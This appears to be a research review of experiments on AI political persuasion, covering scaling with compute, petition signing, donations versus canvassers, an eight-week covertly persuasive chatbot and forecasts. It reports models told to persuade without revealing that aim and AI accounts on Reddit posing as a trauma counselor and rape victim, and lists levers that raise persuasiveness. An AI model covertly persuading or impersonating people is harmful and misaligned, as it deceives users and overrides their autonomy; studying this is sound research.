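By that rule, the Levers study's gain of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute would shrink to about 0.6 points after a month and 0.2 after ten months. This is a rough extrapolation, because no study has compared models of different sizes at follow-up. Testing it would be expensive because, on the first section's assumptions, detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two models takes roughly 25,000 people per model.

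### Signing petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults that tested whether models could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs.

Leading commercial models talked with participants for about 7 minutes on average, under instructions to get them to sign a petition without revealing that aim. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. Everyone then had the chance to sign. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate page, agreed to receive updates from the organization behind the petition, and clicked to sign.

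| Outcome | September 2025 (8,000 responses) | March 2026 (9,950 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed charity money to the organization, not elsewhere | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | Not measured |
| Clicks in a tedious task that raised money | +2.3 (out of 100) | Not measured |

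The effect on clicks depended partly on a single petition, about child poverty, and was no longer significant when that petition was excluded. The other effects were fairly consistent across petitions.

These are large effects for a short conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomized experiments on petition signing and found that their own effects matched or exceeded many of those reported, including some from face-to-face canvassing. But the control group heard nothing about the cause before being asked to sign. Some of the effect may therefore come from participants finding out that the problem exists, which they could also have learned from a leaflet.

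The rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points does not show that newer models are better at getting people to act, because the researchers changed some of the petitions and most of the instructions between the experiments, along with some of the models.

### Are persuasive models also better at getting people to act?

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the models and instructions that change opinions most also produce the most petition signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These results don't support measuring only opinions and assuming that behavior follows.

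These correlations are very imprecise because there are so few conditions, with 95% intervals running from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8. Each condition in the first experiment also had only about 430 people, so chance could shift its signing rate by up to 5 percentage points. A moderate relationship between opinion change and action could easily have gone undetected.

The results for the information prompt are stronger evidence because they come from comparing large, randomly assigned groups. In the first experiment, telling models to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts. But the two approaches increased signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. In the second experiment, giving facts was again among the best of the eight strategies at changing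 opinions, but it produced the fewest additional signatures.

| Strategy | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Move from shared values to stated intentions to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The results for the other four strategies fell between those in the last two rows. These strategies were arousing emotion, describing the person as someone who acts on their values, having them imagine regretting inaction, and giving facts about what one person's action can achieve. The choice of strategy mattered less for signing than for opinions. The weakest strategy had about two thirds of the strongest one's effect on signing, while effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

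One explanation is that the people whose opinions change are different from the people who are prompted to act. In an additional analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Existing supporters may need a reason to act now rather than more evidence.

This limits how much a campaign that wants signatures or votes can learn from a curve showing how opinion change grows with model scale. A larger model that states more facts may change more opinions without getting more people to act. The petition experiments can't show whether this happens, because they tested only leading commercial models, which had broadly similar effects.

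### Raising money for Save the Children

In the last experiment of the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers raised money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After a typed conversation with a median length of 10 minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

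People who talked with Claude gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 points more than the control group (1.5 to 11.6). The difference between the two was 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1), or about 15 pence per person. The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who donated gave more.

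Because of what they had learned from the petition experiments, the researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve instead of giving it the usual information prompt. The result therefore shows that a model with instructions suited to the goal can outperform professionals at getting people to act, but not that the model's lead in changing opinions caused its lead in donations.

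In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. Participants had also only just earned the bonus, and giving it away took no effort. It is harder for a fundraiser to persuade someone to set up a monthly payment from their bank account.

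About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another chance to donate. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. Claude's lead was 1.4 percentage points (−2.2 to 5.0), so most of its original lead was gone. But if 14% of the original lead had survived, as with the models' effect on opinions, it would be about 2 points, too little for this follow-up to detect.

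How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A donation or a vote still counts if the person later changes their mind, so a persuader who can choose when to make the case needs the effect to last only until the person acts.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In all these experiments, people received payment to have a conversation that was designed to persuade them. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to everyday use. Kalla, who also worked on the Yale benchmark, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

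- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- the same kind of chatbot without this modification
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no measure of support for the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

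If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the two effects are about 0.9 and 9 points. The second is close to the 9.4-point average in the Levers study, so it is unlikely that the covert chatbot failed because these participants were unusually hard to persuade.

The covert effect may be zero. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error would be up to 0.09 standard deviations, so the true effect could be as high as about 0.12, which is still only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

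### Why the gap could be so large

The average effect on a whole group combines two quantities:

average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

If the covert chatbot was as persuasive as the open one whenever it had the chance to argue, an average effect of 0.034 would mean that it had that chance with only 9% of its users (0.034 / 0.36). At the other extreme, it may have had that chance with every user and barely persuaded them. Both cases produce the same average effect, so we can't distinguish them by comparing the groups.

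An important part of the explanation is probably that people can use a chatbot for weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy. It may also matter that people who do mention it can ignore the argument, change the subject or close the window. They may also be the people with the firmest views.

Even people who see the argument could be less affected by it if they are paying attention to something else. A person who wants help with an essay on taxes is trying to finish the essay rather than reconsider an opinion. The chatbot also has to fit its argument into a useful answer, which leaves less room for the many factual claims that seem to make open conversations persuasive.

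Timing may also widen the gap, because some covert arguments came weeks before the end of the study and their effects had time to fade, whereas the open conversation came at the end. If only 40% of each covert argument's effect remained, the chatbot could have reached 24% of its users and still produced the same average effect.

Secrecy is an unlikely reason for the small effect. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), however, reports that a general warning before the conversation offers some protection. Secrecy should therefore either make no difference or help the persuader, so it would not explain why the covert chatbot did so much worse.

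Researchers could separate exposure from persuasiveness by recording when the topic first comes up in conversations with the covert chatbot and with the unmodified one. The two chatbots behave the same way up to that point, so researchers could fairly compare people who raised the topic with one chatbot to people who raised it with the other. People who never raised it would be a poor comparison group, because people who like to discuss economic policy differ from others in other ways.

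Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The study is good evidence about a chatbot that waits for one topic to come up, but weaker evidence about one that raises politics itself or slants its answers on many topics, or about people who ask it how to vote. It did not compare weaker and stronger models, so it can't show whether a model that is more persuasive in experiments would also persuade more in everyday use.

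### Reaching people and persuading them

Chen and colleagues had separated these two steps in their 2025 study. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message. In practice, a campaign has to pay for both:

cost per persuaded person = cost of reaching one person / share of those reached who are persuaded

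If getting one voter to talk with a chatbot costs $8 and the conversation persuades 13% of voters, each persuaded voter costs about $62. These numbers are only an illustration, but the result is within the range of $48 to $74 that Chen and colleagues estimated from simulations, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. However, they concluded that traditional methods were much easier to scale up, because a campaign can buy more advertising but can't easily find millions of people willing to chat about politics.

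In the Levers study, a tenfold increase in compute would raise the average effect from 9.4 to about 11 points. If the share of people persuaded rises in proportion, the cost per persuaded person falls by about 14%, the same saving as reaching 17% more people for the same money.

In the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each viewer, citing work by Tappin, a co-author. In the third experiment of the Levers study, the most persuasive commercial model was less than 1.5 times as persuasive as the least persuasive one, while one social media post can easily reach a thousand times as many people as another.

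### The skeptics and the replies to them

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In another article, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon adds that people already discount or avoid messages from politicians and news outlets they distrust, and will probably treat AI the same way.

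In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if models were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, their influence should be visible by now. The experiments test what Tadepalli calls "easy-mode persuasion", with willing participants who read long messages and may not hold strong views. Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the 2026 US midterm elections. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

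The text-message figures show how strongly reach can limit influence. If the chatbot persuaded a fifth of the people who stayed engaged, as open conversations did in Kalla's experiment, it would win over about 3 to 7 of every 10,000 voters contacted. The total would be that low because few voters replied, and the figures don't measure how persuasive the chatbot was with those who did. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Tadepalli's source for these figures, also describes some campaigns as using the technology mainly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

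Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasiveness, because many things can cause a polling error of that size and AI-generated advertisements differ from conversations with a model.

Linch agrees that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals in the real world, but argues that experiments may also understate what models can do, because ethics rules prevent most researchers from letting a model lie about who it is. Researchers from Zurich did allow this in a covert experiment on a Reddit forum, where AI accounts posed as a trauma counselor and a rape victim, among others. Linch reports that the accounts changed people's minds more successfully than 98% of human users. In an OpenAI test that used the same kind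 of arguments, paid raters had placed the same model, GPT-4o, at only about the 78th percentile.

The two percentiles are hard to compare, because one measures how good arguments seemed to raters and the other how often readers said they had changed their minds. The forum's users also ask others to challenge their views, so the accounts didn't have to win anyone's attention. The experiment still shows that models can persuade unpaid readers, at least where people come looking for arguments.

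Part of this disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships, so a model that can't get people to listen is a poor persuader. Under the experiments' narrower definition, the same model could be an excellent persuader with a small audience. Scaling curves measure only the narrower ability, and a model could improve at either ability without improving at the other.

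The audience may also grow without any campaign paying for it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that the real-world effect may depend on how often they do so. The effects of repeated open conversations could add up, or each conversation could simply restore what had faded since the last. The experiments described here can't show which happens, because they measured the effect of a single open conversation on each issue.

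## What can be forecast from these results?

If training compute keeps growing as it has since 2020, scale alone should make leading models about 1 point more persuasive each year. This trend isn't enough to forecast how persuasive models will be in a given year, because the largest measured gains came from post-training and instructions, and nobody can predict when developers will find the next ones.

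### What more compute would add

In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues put the persuasive effect of a leading model in 2025 at 10.6 points. Combined with their slope for all models, this gives a simple forecasting formula:

P = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(C / C₂₀₂₅)

Here P is the predicted effect in points, C is the new model's pre-training compute, and C₂₀₂₅ is the compute of the leading models of 2025.

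| Compute relative to 2025 | Predicted effect | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 12.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| 100 times | 13.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 to 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 15.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 to 6.4 |

The intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the slope. They are valid only if the line stays straight far beyond the largest model in the data.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Since log₁₀(5) is about 0.7, scale alone should add 1.59 × 0.7 ≈ 1.1 points a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold growth gives a range of 1.0 to 1.2 points a year.

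Growth in training compute could slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their compute faster than the world's total supply of AI compute has grown. Once they use a much larger share of that supply, their growth will depend on how fast the total grows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate, scale would add only 0.6 points a year.

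The forecast depends more on the choice of slope than on the growth rate. Among models with developer post-training, which include all the leading commercial ones, the estimated slope was only 0.32. That would mean a gain of 0.2 points a year, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.3, so the data for these models are compatible with no yearly gain from scale.

The expert-persuader study allows a rough check. Its models all used the information prompt, which in the Levers study beat the average of the eight instructions by about 2 to 3 points. Adding this difference to the formula's estimate gives 12.6 to 13.6 points for a leading model in 2025 and about 1 point more a year later. The expert-persuader study measured 12.9 to 13.9 points, depending on the analysis, which is equally consistent with a 1-point gain and no gain.

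### Combining all the levers

Someone who wants to persuade people would combine the best model, instruction and training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that this combination moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation.

Finding the best combination is hard because some combinations score well by luck. Suppose 100 combinations all have a true effect of 10 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The highest measured effect would be about 17.5 points.

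The researchers avoided this problem with a method called cross-fitting:

1. They divided the conversations into parts and set one part aside.
2. On the remaining parts, they trained a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted opinion change from the experiment, model, post-training, instruction and use of personalization.
3. They used it to predict the results of the conversations they had set aside, then repeated the process until every conversation had a prediction.
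4. They selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how far opinions had actually moved.

A participant's own answers never affected the prediction for their conversation, so a conversation could not make the top 500 just because that participant happened to change their mind. With 500 conversations and the spread of 12.5 points assumed in the first section, the margin of error is still at least 1.1 points.

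A strong model that is told to use facts seems to persuade people nearly as well as the full combination does. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 15.5 points and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved it by 15.4, and only about half of those conversations used the reward model.

To reach 15.9 points through scale alone, a leading model of 2025 would have to gain 5.3 points. The formula gives

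C / C₂₀₂₅ = 10^(5.3 / 1.59) ≈ 2,150

so it would need roughly 2,000 times as much compute. At fivefold growth a year, that takes nearly five years. The uncertainty in the slope alone stretches the answer from about 300 to 90,000 times, or from three and a half to seven years. Even the low end is a huge increase compared with the cost of writing a better instruction.

Among participants who initially disagreed with the model's position, the combined effect was 26.1 points in the accepted version and 26.5 in the preprint, compared with 15.2 for the average conversation. The difference between versions is too small to affect any forecast. The accepted version still gives the effect as 74.3% above average, which matches 26.5 (26.1 is 72% above), so only one of the two numbers may have been updated.

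### Why a compute curve is not a calendar

Developers can make a model more capable without using more compute by improving its design, data and training methods. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in models' capabilities. He adds that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations.

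A training run of 10²⁶ operations is smaller than the Levers study's estimates for GPT-4.5 (2.1 × 10²⁶) and Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶), both from early 2025. According to the formula, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations should be about 1 point less persuasive than one trained with Grok-3's compute. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, was consistently the best performer in the expert-persuader study.

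Anthropic has not published the compute for that model. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the company's figure includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below 10²⁶ and that Anthropic's largest models may be above it. If the guess is right, one of the most persuasive models tested so far used less than a quarter of Grok-3's compute.

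One possible fix is to count algorithmic progress as extra compute. If, for illustration, better methods made each operation three times as effective every year, a fivefold increase in operations would count as a fifteenfold increase, and the yearly gain would rise from 1.1 to 1.9 points. This calculation assumes that better methods improve persuasion as much as extra compute does, which nobody has tested.

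The two may not even be separable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large models more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new design has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, but by 4 in one of 10²⁵. Under the persuasion formula, that design would add less than 0.1 points to the small model and about 1 point to the large one.

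Past rates of progress can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed set of code that it kept out of training, measured by pre-training loss (lower is better). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated progress on this measure in 2026. These figures come from one company and measure prediction of code, so they don't show that persuasiveness has sped up.

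Pre-training loss also doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model. The two had roughly the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 for general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best capability scores began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that labs began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

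However, general capability cannot reliably replace compute in the formula. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was far more capable than GPT-3.5 but hardly more persuasive. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers in mathematics or programming may make a chatbot only slightly more persuasive, while a change in its style could make it much more so.

### How earlier predictions turned out

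*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) predicted an "imminent ceiling" on the benefit of making models larger, but only for static messages and models of the current design. Nobody has repeated the experiment with much larger models, so the prediction is still unresolved.

The closest evidence comes from the Levers study, where a message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion 0.8 points more than one by GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had an estimated 5.5 times as much compute, so the single-message slope implies a gain of 1.1 to 2.1 points. The observed gain is a little smaller, which is consistent with a ceiling, but the two messages come from separate experiments on different issues.

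The preprint also said that future models might keep getting more persuasive, contrary to its prediction, by writing longer and more detailed messages that give readers more new information. In conversation, leading models have since become more persuasive partly by stating more facts. The "imminent ceiling" therefore predicted AI persuasion as a whole poorly, although the researchers never claimed that it applied that broadly.

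Hackenburg and colleagues made a more successful prediction in the Levers study. They reasoned that if information drives persuasion, AI could surpass even elite human persuaders, because it can produce so much information almost instantly. A year later, models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points. The models' lead over coached debaters disappeared when the models had to write at human speed and length, which also supported the reasoning behind the prediction.

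This success is limited because the prediction was only that AI "could" do this, with no date or probability, so it would have been hard to prove wrong. The test also suited the models. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, which may have slowed humans who would normally paste in prepared answers. All the conversations were typed and between strangers, and people may be more persuasive face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

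The best-known prediction is older. In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI would probably be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Altman added that this might lead to very strange outcomes. The post, which Tadepalli quotes, makes three claims that deserve separate verdicts:

- **Superhuman persuasion.** This has come true for typed conversations about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a new persuader drawn from any of the human groups in their first two experiments would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the models. It remains untested for speech, long relationships and high-stakes decisions.
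- **Well before general intelligence.** The order is right so far, because no system yet surpasses people at everything. Whether the gap is long enough to count as "well before" depends on when one does.
- **Strange outcomes.** There is little sign of these yet. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Those operations used older models, though, and successful ones are less likely to be caught.

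None of the three predictions specified all three of an experiment, an effect size and a date, but the formula can be used to make one that does. On current trends, the compute of leading models should reach 25 times its 2025 level in 2027. If only scale changes, a model of that size should beat a leading 2025 model by 2.2 points (interval 1.5 to 3.0) in the same experiment with the same instructions. A much larger lead would suggest that post-training had also helped. A lead near zero would count against the formula, unless changes in post-training had made the newer model less persuasive.

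### Who gains, and when to test again

Each way of making a model more persuasive helps different people and calls for a new test at a different time.

| Lever | Measured gain (points) | Who can use it | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 1.6 | Companies that can afford the largest training runs | After a much larger run |
| Developer post-training | Up to 3.5 | The developer, then anyone with access to the model | After every significant update |
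| Reward model | 2.3 (open models), 0.6 (commercial) | Anyone with enough measured conversations | When such data or a trained reward model becomes available |
| Information prompt | 2.3 | Anyone who can write an instruction | When a better strategy appears, and with each new model |
| Personalization | 0.4 | Anyone with data about the audience | When models gain access to richer personal histories |

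Instructions given to a model spread persuasive power much more widely than scale would. If scale mattered most, that power would be concentrated among a few companies and their richest customers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with wealthier opponents.

Even if both sides in a referendum had equal access to the same model, its developer could influence the result by training it to decline one side's requests or to argue for that side less forcefully. A test that measures only the model's average persuasiveness would not detect this, so evaluators should also check whether it argues equally well for opposing positions.

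Data is the scarce resource for reward models. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow the researchers to share most of their transcripts from the expert-persuader study, partly for privacy and partly because anyone could use transcripts labeled with changes of opinion to train a persuasive model. A company that collected similar data from its own users would not need to run an experiment on this scale.

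Compute is a poor basis for deciding when to run new tests. A rule that required them only after a tenfold increase in compute would not have required one for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which had the same estimated compute as its predecessor, or for the information prompt, which required no training.

Regular testing would not be very expensive. Under the first section's assumptions, about 500 people per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.2 points, and about 2,000 would give the same chance of detecting a difference of 1.1. Each test should include an older model for comparison. It should also use more than one instruction, because GPT-5 was much less persuasive when told to use facts.

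Published results will lag behind the technology unless models are tested for persuasiveness before release. The expert-persuader study finished its main experiments in May 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, Anthropic has three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the newest of which scores well above the company's best public model on general capability. Only the developer, or evaluators it lets in, could measure how persuasive such a model is before its release.

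### What could stop the rise?

The opinion scale ends at 100, which limits how far people can be persuaded. If people start at 50 on average, the largest possible average effect is 50 points, about three times the 15.9 points of the best combination. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, reaching that limit would require compute to grow by a factor of about 10²⁵, so the limit is no practical obstacle to further gains from more compute.

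People who already agree with a position have less room to move toward it. In the expert-persuader study, the models' lead over humans was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial support (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those with fairly high support (the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the smaller room for change explains part of this difference. As models improve, an experiment that includes many supporters will understate how much better the models have become at persuading opponents.

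Readers' attention is a closer limit, at least for persuasion that relies on facts. The unrestricted models in that study wrote roughly 1,900 words and made 37 factual claims per conversation, which takes about 8 minutes to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. Doubling the number of claims in the same style would raise the reading time to 16 minutes and add at most about 2.6 points, based on the curve from the test with restricted models. Models already write far faster than people read, so further gains would have to come from choosing better arguments or stating them more briefly. Outside paid experiments, most people will stop reading much sooner.

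People may also become more resistant to AI persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 US adults talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying the model was biased against their party. The conversation corrected their misconception 28% less than it did for people who read a neutral message.

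If the same proportion applied to a leading model's 10.6 points, the warning would remove about 3 points, nearly as much as a hundredfold increase in compute adds. That comparison is loose because correcting a misconception differs from changing a policy opinion. Most of the effect also remained despite the warning. Telling people only that a message comes from an AI seems to do less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

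Why people distrust a chatbot may therefore matter more than whether they know it is a machine. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that politicians increasingly say chatbots take sides. If their supporters come to believe this, the same model could become less persuasive from one year to the next.
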